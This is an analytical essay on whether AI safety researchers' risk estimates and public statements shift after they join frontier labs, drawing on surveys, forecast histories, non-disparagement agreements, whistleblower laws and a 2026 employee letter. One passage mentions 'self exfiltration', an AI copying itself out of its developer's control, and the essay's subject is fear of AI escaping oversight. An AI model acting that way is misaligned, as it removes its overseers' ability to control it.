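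In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, some independent and the rest from a dozen organisations. These organisations included MIRI, Open Philanthropy and several university centres, but not OpenAI or DeepMind. Seventy-five researchers (56 percent) replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent.

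Nine months later, the median for unintended behaviour in Bensinger's survey was 30 percent. That is 1.35 higher in log-odds than the 2020 median, more than twice the effect of the job in the invented example of a hire who grew calmer. If the same people had answered both surveys, the 2020 median should have been the higher one, because its definition covered wars and deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that go wrong.

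One of the 2020 organisers joined Bensinger in the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results* to work out why. They considered several explanations, all to do with how the surveys were done rather than a change of mind across the field:

- MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an affiliation in 2021, but only 1 of 43 in 2020.
- Bensinger invited anyone who had done a lot of work on long-term AI topics. The 2020 survey was meant for people who had taken time to form their own view of the risk, and it reached more organisations whose main concern was not advanced AI.
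- The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger asked people to write in a number.
- A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even if the authors meant much the same thing by both.
- Bensinger's survey was much shorter, so it may have drawn replies from busier or less interested people.

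MIRI's share of respondents explains only a small part of the gap. Leaving out the five who identified themselves as MIRI staff lowers Bensinger's mean from 40 percent to about 35, still well above 23. Some respondents who gave no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI, but there would have to be many of them to explain the rest of the gap.

The wording may matter more. One respondent gave 50 percent for unintended behaviour, then wrote that the answer would be more like 15 percent, or 1.7 lower in log-odds, on a narrower reading that left out futures where nobody builds advanced AI. Readers also disagreed about what "drastically" meant. Bensinger would have counted losing a tenth of the future's value as drastic, while others thought that most of it had to be lost. He said he would probably put a number in the question if he ran the survey again.

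The discussion also touched on whether researchers outside the labs say what they think. The researcher who had compiled the spreadsheet of existential risk estimates noticed that Bensinger's results would rank about fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates, even though many of those came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing to publish a number, since people who call the risk large may sound like cranks. Another reader had noticed that when he thought high probabilities of transformative AI arriving would put people off, he gave them unusually low ones. He had also felt uneasy answering 65 percent in the 2020 survey when he expected colleagues he respected to answer 10 percent.

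If such reticence were the main explanation, anonymous surveys should generally produce higher numbers than public statements. The spreadsheet's compiler noted that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Some people outside the labs evidently understate their views in public, but these surveys do not show that the field as a whole does.

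### The same people three years later

Asking the same people twice is a better way to measure ordinary drift in their views. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this with machine learning researchers, most of whom would not call themselves safety researchers. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey and received 84 replies in 2019 and early 2020. They could match 49 of those replies to usable earlier answers.

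In 2016 and again in 2019, 49 people forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, Zhang and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause. The combined forecasts also don't show how each person's answer changed, and some may have moved by decades in either direction.

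Respondents newly recruited in 2019 gave almost the same date as the full 2016 sample, 2060 compared with 2058, though the definitions differed slightly. But over the same period, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 13 of 18 narrower achievements. For example, they expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller about 25 years sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

The form of the question changed forecasts more than three years of news did. Some participants named the year by which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of the event, and others gave its probability within a set number of years. Naming a year shortened the expected wait by 57 percent. A researcher who answered one form before joining a lab and the other afterwards could appear to have changed her mind even if she hadn't.

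The median probability that such machines would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, also fell, from 5 percent in 2016 to 2 percent in 2019. That is a fall of 0.95 in log-odds, slightly more than the hire's total fall in the worked example. But most of the 2019 respondents had not answered in 2016, and when people answer in small round numbers, changes in log-odds look larger than they are. Zhang and colleagues also combined the five possible outcomes into one score, which became only slightly more favourable, by an amount that chance could explain.

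The risk figure rose again in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The wording had changed again, and fewer than one in six of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took existential risk for granted. If sceptics refused more often than others, the survey overstated the field's worry.

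There is less evidence of drift among safety researchers themselves. In the 2020 survey, 69 percent reported that, since their first year in the field, they had lowered their probability for the well-known scenario in which a single hostile AI rapidly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. They were relying on memory, and some may have lowered it only because other disasters had come to seem more likely. Still, none of them were recruited through OpenAI or DeepMind, so a lab hire who reports the same change may simply be following a shift across the field.

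Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. In 2020, the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). People this unsure can easily give a different number the next year without having learned anything.

Bensinger told a reader that he had no plans to repeat his survey, but someone could still resurvey his 44 respondents, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs. At the same 24 percent response rate, about 11 would reply, and only some of those would have joined a lab since 2021.

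### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked guests to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more.

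One reader objected that the organisers favoured people who already shared certain views, gave them essays by the most prominent supporters of those views, polled them, and then presented the result as what the field's leaders think. He guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the guest list was selective but considered this fair for an event about existential risk. He doubted that the essays had changed many answers, since guests had probably thought about these questions before and many had probably completed the survey before reading the essays. He also thought the results showed a wide range of opinion.

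Another critic named five schools of thought that the invitations might have neglected, including the pessimists around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who share Anthropic's more favourable view of competing at the frontier. A guest estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The choice of guests can easily change the averages, since ten more people who put the risk at 80 percent would have raised the mean from 34 to 41. The published results group respondents by how soon they expect advanced AI, but not by employer, so they don't allow a comparison between labs and outsiders.

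It is tempting to line up the three surveys and look for a trend.

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | Any time | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Any time | 44 | 30% | 40% |
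| Summit guests, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause specified | Before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The field appears slightly less worried than in 2021, with the median down from 30 percent to 25, but much more worried than in 2020. Bensinger's other question, about too little safety research, had a median of 20 percent, so using it as the 2021 baseline turns the fall into a rise.

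The 2026 question did not mention AI, which could raise estimates by including other risks. One guest attributed most of their probability of extinction to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 2100 end date lowers estimates because it excludes later catastrophes. In the 2020 survey, asking only about the next 50 years lowered the median from 10 percent to 5 percent. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences on the 2026 answers, so the true trend could be up, down or flat.

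A flat trend in concern would need explaining, because Axios describes dramatic advances within a year in how independently AI models can work, how well they can attack computer systems and how much they speed up AI research. Researchers who became more worried about the pace of progress may have become less worried about something else, such as how hard it is to control current models.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts after leaving OpenAI

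Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are better documented than almost anyone's, and they cover the years before, during and after his time at OpenAI. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. His colleague Eli Lifland has collected Kokotajlo's past estimates of the year by which there is a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

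Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022 and 2027 by the end of that year. What he saw inside the company may not explain the change. In 2020, while he worked at nonprofits, his median had already fallen from about 2050 to 2030, though Lifland inferred the 2050 figure from a related forecast, and the 2030 figure was for a point of no return rather than AGI itself. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave outsiders a reason to revise their forecasts.

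His median stayed at 2027 for at least nine months after he left in April 2024. It was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. By April 2026 it had moved earlier by about a year and a half, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An outsider's forecast therefore moved more than two years later and then more than halfway back within about a year, so the two-year change at OpenAI is not unusual by comparison.

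The last revision mainly concerned the date when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for that date from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to AI Futures Project, the most important evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every five and a half months and now thought it doubled every four.

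He also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must complete 80 percent of the time to reach the milestone, from three years of human work to one. He made this change because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, had impressed him. It removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, which at a steady four months each brings the date forward by a little over six months. His impression of one publicly available model can thus account for roughly a third of the revision. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

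Lifland's forecasts followed a similar course. His median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, and his date for automated software engineering then moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the early 2026 revision. The two men share data and a forecasting model, so their forecasts are not independent, but starting a job at a lab can't explain either man's change. Lifland also remembers moving from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner, which suggests that colleagues can shift a forecast even when no frontier lab is involved.

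Some views change in far less than three months. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one participant first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more closely, he wrote that he was close to Lifland on both milestones and that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may drift more than estimates of its risk. Kokotajlo's probability of catastrophe stayed near 70 percent while he was at OpenAI and just after he left. When asked in 2026 how it had changed, he said he did not track it as closely as his timelines, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical research had roughly cancelled out. Among the summit guests, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. An analyst who used changes in AGI forecasts to estimate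 how much risk estimates normally drift could therefore overestimate that drift and dismiss a real effect of working at a lab as noise.

Some lab staff expect major AI advances sooner than well-informed outsiders do. AI Futures Project reports that several company researchers whom its forecasters respect expect AI to automate AI research sooner than the forecasters do, and it counts this as modest evidence for earlier dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A researcher writing for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, put the chance of that at about 6 percent. A new hire whose views shifted toward these shorter timelines might become more worried about AI.

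## Who stops speaking in public after joining a lab

Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo all kept talking publicly about AI risk after joining a lab, so their records provide no information about colleagues who stopped. The amount of survivorship bias depends on why people stop. If their reasons are unrelated to their opinions, their silence leaves the analyst with less data but doesn't bias it.

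### Counting posts and comments

Every post and comment on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum has a date and an author, so an analyst can count what a researcher wrote per month before and after joining a lab. Nobody appears to have published such counts for safety researchers. The analyst would have to adjust for the forum's overall trend, because almost everyone posts less on a site that is losing users. To do this, the analyst would divide the researcher's monthly count after joining by the count before, then divide that ratio by the same ratio for the whole forum.

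Suppose a researcher writes 72 posts and comments in the year before she joins a lab and 36 in the year after, while the forum's total falls by a quarter. Had she followed the forum's trend, she would have written 54, so she wrote two thirds of the expected number. If the posts and comments were independent, the 95 percent interval for that ratio would be about 0.45 to 0.99. The real uncertainty is larger because one argument can produce thirty comments in a weekend. Full posts alone are too rare to be much evidence about one person. With six before and three after, the ratio is again two thirds, but the interval is 0.17 to 2.7.

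The forum's total is also a crude baseline. It includes contributions from newcomers, and someone who has argued on the same site for eight years may tire of it without changing jobs. A fairer comparison would be with members who joined the forum at about the same time, wrote about as much and stayed outside the labs.

A count can also miss changes of subject and venue. A researcher might post as often as before but stop giving opinions about risk and only announce papers. Another might move from LessWrong to X, and an analyst who looked only at LessWrong would record her as silent. Analysts therefore need to count statements about risk separately, in every place where the person speaks publicly.

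Hubinger published 20 LessWrong posts between August 2023 and July 2025, most of them with co-authors. That is a little under one a month, so he clearly kept posting publicly while at Anthropic. Finding out whether he posts less than he used to would require the same count for his years at MIRI.

### Why a new hire might go quiet

Silence has several possible causes, and they would probably leave different patterns.

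| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Workload | Fewer posts on every subject, including those unrelated to AI |
| Confidentiality | Fewer technical details about work like the lab's own, while general arguments continue |
| Approval rules | Fewer interviews and quick comments, and longer delays before posts appear |
| Social pressure | Less criticism of the employer, while criticism of rivals continues |
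| Hostile readers | A move from open forums to private documents and conversations |
| Legal agreements | Silence about the company that lasts after the person leaves |

Carlsmith considered most of these before he started at Anthropic, and mentioned that simply being busy could get in the way of his writing. Most of the essays on his website were not part of his job at Open Philanthropy, but the organisation accommodated the time and energy they took. His output there is therefore a high baseline, and if he writes less at Anthropic, one reason may be that few employers are so accommodating.

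He also expected to see confidential information, though he did not think it would much affect his writing about the broader issues. Confidentiality probably restricts an experimentalist more. If unpublished results change her mind, she can give a new estimate without reasons or say nothing, and a careful person may prefer to say nothing.

Social pressure can discourage employees from speaking publicly without any explicit threat. In a LessWrong discussion about speaking out, a former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear around talking publicly" at OpenAI, and a milder version at DeepMind. Looking back, he could often find nothing concrete that had justified the fear. Even during a period when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. Neither the company's written rules nor a list of people it had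 punished would have revealed this fear.

Dismissals are hard to interpret. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The three, who want stronger legal protection, say that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining staff draw a lesson from this alone. If they are right, a dismissal can discourage others from speaking even if the company's account is true.

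Readers can make speaking unpleasant too. Under Carlsmith's farewell post, people asked how much his pay would rise, why he would accept shares in Anthropic, and why he had not signed a statement against superintelligence. Someone questioned whether a man whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job. Most of the questions were fair, and Carlsmith answered the one about equity at length. But academics who post arguments about alignment seldom have to defend their salaries in the comments. Carlsmith had expected such closer scrutiny and wrote that it could discourage someone from discussing a subject at all.

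### Carlsmith's terms with Anthropic

Carlsmith was used to writing in public and spent a fair amount of time settling the rules with Anthropic before he joined. They depend on the subject:

- For public writing specifically about his work at Anthropic, such as the design of Claude's constitution, he needs the company's approval.
- On everything else, including AI, he can write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, without the approval of Anthropic's communications team.
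- He keeps that team informally updated about the writing on AI that he plans to do.

The third term gives Anthropic no veto, but it lets the communications team object. Someone who has to tell a colleague about a critical essay may tone it down before anyone asks. Carlsmith's farewell post is some evidence that this doesn't always happen. He showed it to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before he published it, and he still warned in it that Anthropic itself might cause a catastrophe.

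He also said he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct, or to speak up every time the company did something he disagreed with. His silence during a future controversy will therefore reveal little about his opinion. If he cannot do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will regard that as a strong reason to leave.

These are Carlsmith's terms, and he had unusual bargaining power because he had a large readership and seven years of published work, and the company wanted him for a particular role. A doctoral student hired to run experiments may not have thought to negotiate. If other hires have stricter terms, Carlsmith's continued writing would lead outsiders to underestimate how much the standard rules restrict people.

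### Agreements that apply after someone leaves

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues report that refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in vested shares, which he had already earned. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

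In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked AI companies to promise not to make any agreement that prohibits criticism over risk, The Hill reported. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

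Anthropic has faced similar complaints about its severance agreements with some departing employees. A critic on the EA Forum says the agreements contained non-disparagement clauses that signers had to keep secret, and that Anthropic dropped these clauses only after the outcry over OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder described the agreements as ambiguous. The critic disputes this, citing former employees who say the clauses were explicit and that the company rejected at least one attempt to change them.

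An agreement signed on departure mainly affects people who have already left. It can explain why a current employee stopped posting only if she knew the terms in advance and was protecting her shares. Kokotajlo's departure allowed a test because he was free to speak afterwards, but if a colleague signed the agreement and then said nothing about OpenAI, nobody could tell whether she was content or bound by contract. If the agreement itself is secret, outsiders cannot even tell which former employees may talk.

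A non-disparagement agreement doesn't necessarily stop anyone from giving a p(doom), because saying that AI could kill everyone is a claim about a technology, while calling a company careless is criticism of an employer. The two overlap when the speaker thinks a particular company might cause the catastrophe, as Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might. A cautious signer would probably avoid both kinds of statement.

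### What the law protects in 2026

California has the most specific law in force. The text of SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from adopting any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of law. She may report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, an authorised investigator or someone with authority over her at the company, according to National Law Review.

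The law's threshold is high, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the law also covers fewer people than its early supporters wanted, because late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

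In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in implementing it. AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers, notes that the protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts come under EU law. That excludes most staff in San Francisco and normally those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. People who work with AI providers can also send reports to the EU's AI Office through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

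These laws give little protection to a researcher who wants to tell the public what she thinks. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general that a model is about to cause a disaster, but not statements made to journalists, on podcasts or on LessWrong. A statement such as "I now think the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent" also discloses neither a violation nor a specific danger. The employer's own rules still matter far more for ordinary risk statements and method statements. The new laws might even lead a researcher to speak less in public, if a confidential report to a regulator seems safer and more useful than a post.

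### Writing for readers who quote the employer

When a lab employee says that people may lose control of AI, a journalist can put the company's name in the headline, whereas a professor who says it is giving her own opinion. In the LessWrong discussion, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind guessed that large companies let staff give interviews only if they trust them not to make remarks that could become a headline like "safety researcher at company A said B". He thought this was normal for any large company.

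Nanda described how the restrictions work for podcasts. A company's communications department often requires the right to edit the recording, and hosts have reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later. An employee who causes trouble may lose permission to speak to the media. Giving interviews without permission is a much bigger offence than posting something provocative on X, even if the post spreads widely. A researcher under such rules might be more frank on a forum than on a podcast.

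Researchers' vocabulary changes too. Nanda mentioned that researchers can make an alarming point in jargon that is hard to turn into a hostile article, such as "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center". Both phrases describe an AI copying itself out of the company's control. A colleague will understand both the same way, but a rater who doesn't know the term may score the jargon as calmer. Anyone rating risk statements should therefore know the field or have a glossary.

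In interviews that are not purely technical, Nanda says only things he believes and leaves out topics on which he cannot say anything worthwhile. He advises the public to assume that anyone addressing a large audience, especially on behalf of a big company, is not fully speaking their mind. He regretted that people who watched his 80,000 Hours interview without knowing this might draw wrong conclusions about his views. A change in what someone leaves out is especially hard to detect, because every sentence in the transcript may be sincere.

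One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move had found that outsiders very commonly dismiss a lab's extinction warnings as serving its business interests. Carlsmith thought Anthropic should choose carefully when to use its credibility to issue warnings, because an industry leader's technical judgement of misalignment carries unusual weight. An employee who accepts that argument could speak less in public while remaining just as worried.

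### Whether lab researchers should take a public stance

Nate Soares of MIRI, Nanda's main opponent in the LessWrong discussion, wants safety researchers at labs to say openly that the race to superintelligence is crazy and that everyone, including their own employer, should stop. He thinks a lab that admits to "lots of risk" is very different from one that asks governments to shut down the whole industry, itself included. He said several elected officials had noticed that the labs were not asking for this.

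Soares suggested that researchers add a friendly aside at the beginning or end of a conversation about technical work, rather than turn every interview into a campaign. Without it, he argued, listeners hear cheerful experts discussing their experiments and conclude that scientists have things under control. If a lab withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because of such an aside, Soares would consider it "alignmentwashing", or using safety research to make a reckless project look respectable. He thought the researcher could probably do better work somewhere else.

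Nanda doubted that a few employees would make much difference when scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton were already giving the warning and the heads of the labs were not. He would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, made the statement Soares wanted. He also thought such statements might lead senior managers, the people he hopes to persuade when safety decisions come up, to regard safety researchers as troublemakers. He recommended circulating a well-argued memo inside the company, or sharing alarming examples of AI behaviour on popular internal channels.

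Soares agreed that an honest attempt to change a lab from within was probably better than a public statement for someone with a low profile. He answered the point about numbers by saying that a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. They still disagreed strongly about the company's reaction. Nanda thinks of a large company as a loose collection of departments, so a cautious press office is weak evidence of whether the engineers will adopt a safer technique. Soares thinks a warning from the press office would be a good occasion to make senior managers decide whether the company wants to silence its safety staff.

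The former OpenAI employee who remembered being afraid had once agreed with Nanda but later came to agree with Soares. He thought most people who worry about public relations are following what others worry about, so a few people who speak honestly can break a taboo that quiet persuasion reinforces. He cited Washington, where he thought years of cautious insider work had made little difference once ChatGPT changed what people were willing to discuss. Another participant replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so its effect showed that evidence changes minds but hardly proved that brave statements do.

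The disagreement depends on facts that nobody in the discussion had, such as how managers treated researchers who had spoken out and how legislators responded to them. The discussion does show that at least one prominent lab researcher deliberately says less in interviews than he believes and considers this a reasonable trade for influence. Nanda also said that most safety staff have no public profile. Many hires who seem silent after joining a lab probably didn't speak publicly before either.

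### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

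*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy on GitHub of the list from the first evening, has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include Hubinger, Carlsmith, Nanda, Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna, Samuel Bowman and Boaz Barak. Joining a lab evidently did not stop these researchers from signing a warning about losing control of AI.

Employees who signed the letter were at little risk of losing their jobs, however, because they were agreeing with their bosses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Some employees may have signed before they knew their company's position, since the letter circulated before publication and had most of its signatures by the first evening.

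Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24 percent) withheld their names. In 2024, six of the 13 signers (46 percent) of a letter accusing the companies of silencing people did the same. The lower share in 2026 is consistent with the employer's attitude mattering, though 13 people are too few to prove it. A quarter still stayed anonymous, which suggests that some feared something other than their current managers, perhaps online abuse or a future employer's reaction.

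We can learn little about safety researchers as a group from the number who signed. Anthropic's 533 signers are more than four times the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai estimated for the company, so most must have other jobs. Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, divided each lab's signatures that evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. The last figure may be too high, because Google's signers include people from its cloud business. Anthropic's staff may have signed at a higher rate because they are more worried, feel freer to speak or were more likely to have seen the letter. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, been on holiday or disliked a phrase in it.

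The text was also mild. Soares called it "softpedaling." Its opening says that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed, which he compared to engineers discussing a bridge that might collapse. He complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures when a signer might mean the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

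People with very different views signed under that wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague at OpenAI wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and looked forward to a thousand beautiful futures. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he announced his resignation. A signature is therefore evidence that someone is willing to speak, but it doesn't indicate how worried they are.

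The letter doesn't contradict Nanda's prediction about the 50 employees either. It asks for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, not for governments to shut down the signers' employers. Nanda wrote in his comment that keeping the option open was "obviously good". Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take on work that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Those signers were at odds with a deal their employers seemed to want, so their letter is better evidence that lab staff will speak publicly when doing so may harm them.

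### How much the silent could change the result

Suppose 20 researchers each gave a p(doom) in public before joining a lab. Three years later, eight of them still give one in public, and two of those eight, or 25 percent, have lowered it. The share of all 20 who lowered their estimate depends on the 12 who no longer give one in public. It is 10 percent (2 of 20) if none of the 12 lowered theirs, and 70 percent (14 of 20) if all of them did.

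The public record cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the silent researchers. If they lowered their estimates at the same rate as the speakers, the overall share is 25 percent. If they were twice as likely to have done so, six of the 12 lowered their estimates and the share is 40 percent. The silent researchers could differ from the speakers in either direction. Those who have stopped worrying may have nothing urgent to post, and those who have grown more frightened may keep quiet because saying so would embarrass their employer.

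Adding a comparison group at first increases the uncertainty. Imagine 20 similar researchers who stayed outside the labs, of whom 16 still give a number, including four who have lowered it. Among those who still give a number, 25 percent have lowered it, the same share as among the hires, so the job seems to have had no effect. But the other four outsiders may also have lowered their numbers, so the true share among all 20 could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent. Subtracting it from the hires' share gives a difference of anywhere from −30 to +50 percentage points.

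Twelve hires stopped giving numbers, compared with four outsiders. If the groups were otherwise alike, the job would account for about eight of the 12, and this estimate doesn't require assumptions about what anyone believes.

Asking the silent people privately would help most. If six of the 12 answered a confidential survey and three said that their estimates had fallen, the possible share of all 20 whose estimates fell would narrow from between 10 and 70 percent to between 25 and 55 percent. Further interviews with the eight speakers could not narrow the range as much.

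## What current and former lab staff say about their own judgement

In 2026 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on LessWrong that safety research "epistemics" at labs are "extremely distorted". Epistemics here means how people form beliefs and correct them. He wanted researchers to count this as a cost when deciding where to work, and to bear it in mind if they did join a lab. When readers asked for examples, he listed six pressures:

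- Labs reward safety work that also makes models more capable or that can go into a product.
- Once a technique works on current models, researchers have little incentive to ask how it might fail on far more powerful ones.
- Staff assume that it is good for the company to move faster and win, a habit he considered especially bad at Anthropic.
- They trust what they can observe much more than abstract arguments.
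- They easily justify their work as a tiny improvement to something huge, and so attempt nothing ambitious.
- They overrate what people inside the labs know and underrate work done elsewhere.

Pay isn't on the list. Most of these pressures would affect statements about method more directly than statements about risk, because they favour experiments on current models over theory about future ones. Researchers outside the labs have also moved towards experiments, and Gao thought people on LessWrong could trust observation slightly more. A hire who gives up theory for experiments may therefore be yielding to pressure, correcting an old mistake, or both.

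Other researchers describe the first pressure differently. In a separate discussion, someone claimed that safety teams at most labs mainly exist to make products less alarming and more obedient. A reply called this very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI, and pointed out that a company has commercial reasons to stop its AI from helping bioterrorists. The pressure may also have grown over time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls being "relatively well-insulated" even as the commercial side of the company started up. He thinks this is probably different now. If so, an analyst who pools people hired in 2019 with people hired in 2025 is combining groups that faced different levels of commercial pressure.

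Gao's testimony carries some weight because he was criticising his own employer, but his readers already distrusted the labs. One reader agreed with him but worried that the comment would win applause just because of that distrust. This reader noted that lab staff could say much the same about LessWrong, which would leave each side with only its prior opinion of the other. Gao partly agreed, saying that LessWrong has its own distortions, roughly in the opposite direction. He advised people to spend time in both places and correct for the distortions of each, though he considered LessWrong much closer to sane.

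The same reader was wary of that advice, because people can easily see themselves as the sensible middle if they choose the two extremes after forming their own view. If forum users put the risk at 60 percent and lab staff put it at 10, the midpoint is 35, but the right answer may not lie between the two estimates.

Another participant quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on what access to secret intelligence does to officials. In Ellsberg's account, a new official soon forgets that he ever lacked the information and starts to see everyone without it as a fool. He takes two or three years to learn how often the secret material is wrong or incomplete, and by then he has stopped listening to outsiders because he keeps wondering what they would say if they knew what he knows. Ellsberg later urged Henry Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of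 American policy in Vietnam, and Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them.

Someone replying in the thread said the description was exactly right about life at a lab, and that the vast majority of lab employees have been there for less than two or three years. If the comparison holds, a hire's respect for outside opinion should fall in the first year and partly recover later. Comparing statements from just before the move with statements from one year after it would then measure the effect at its largest.

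### Whether equity biases safety staff

Frontier labs give their staff much of their pay in shares. When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

An Anthropic employee said his shares did not affect his decisions much. When he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, he did not notice the value of his equity affecting him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it in that setting. Someone objected that people are not aware of everything that influences their choices, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to suspect him. He also said he was biased in many ways, including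 by his social environment, his secure and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being among those in the know. He thought equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of his bias.

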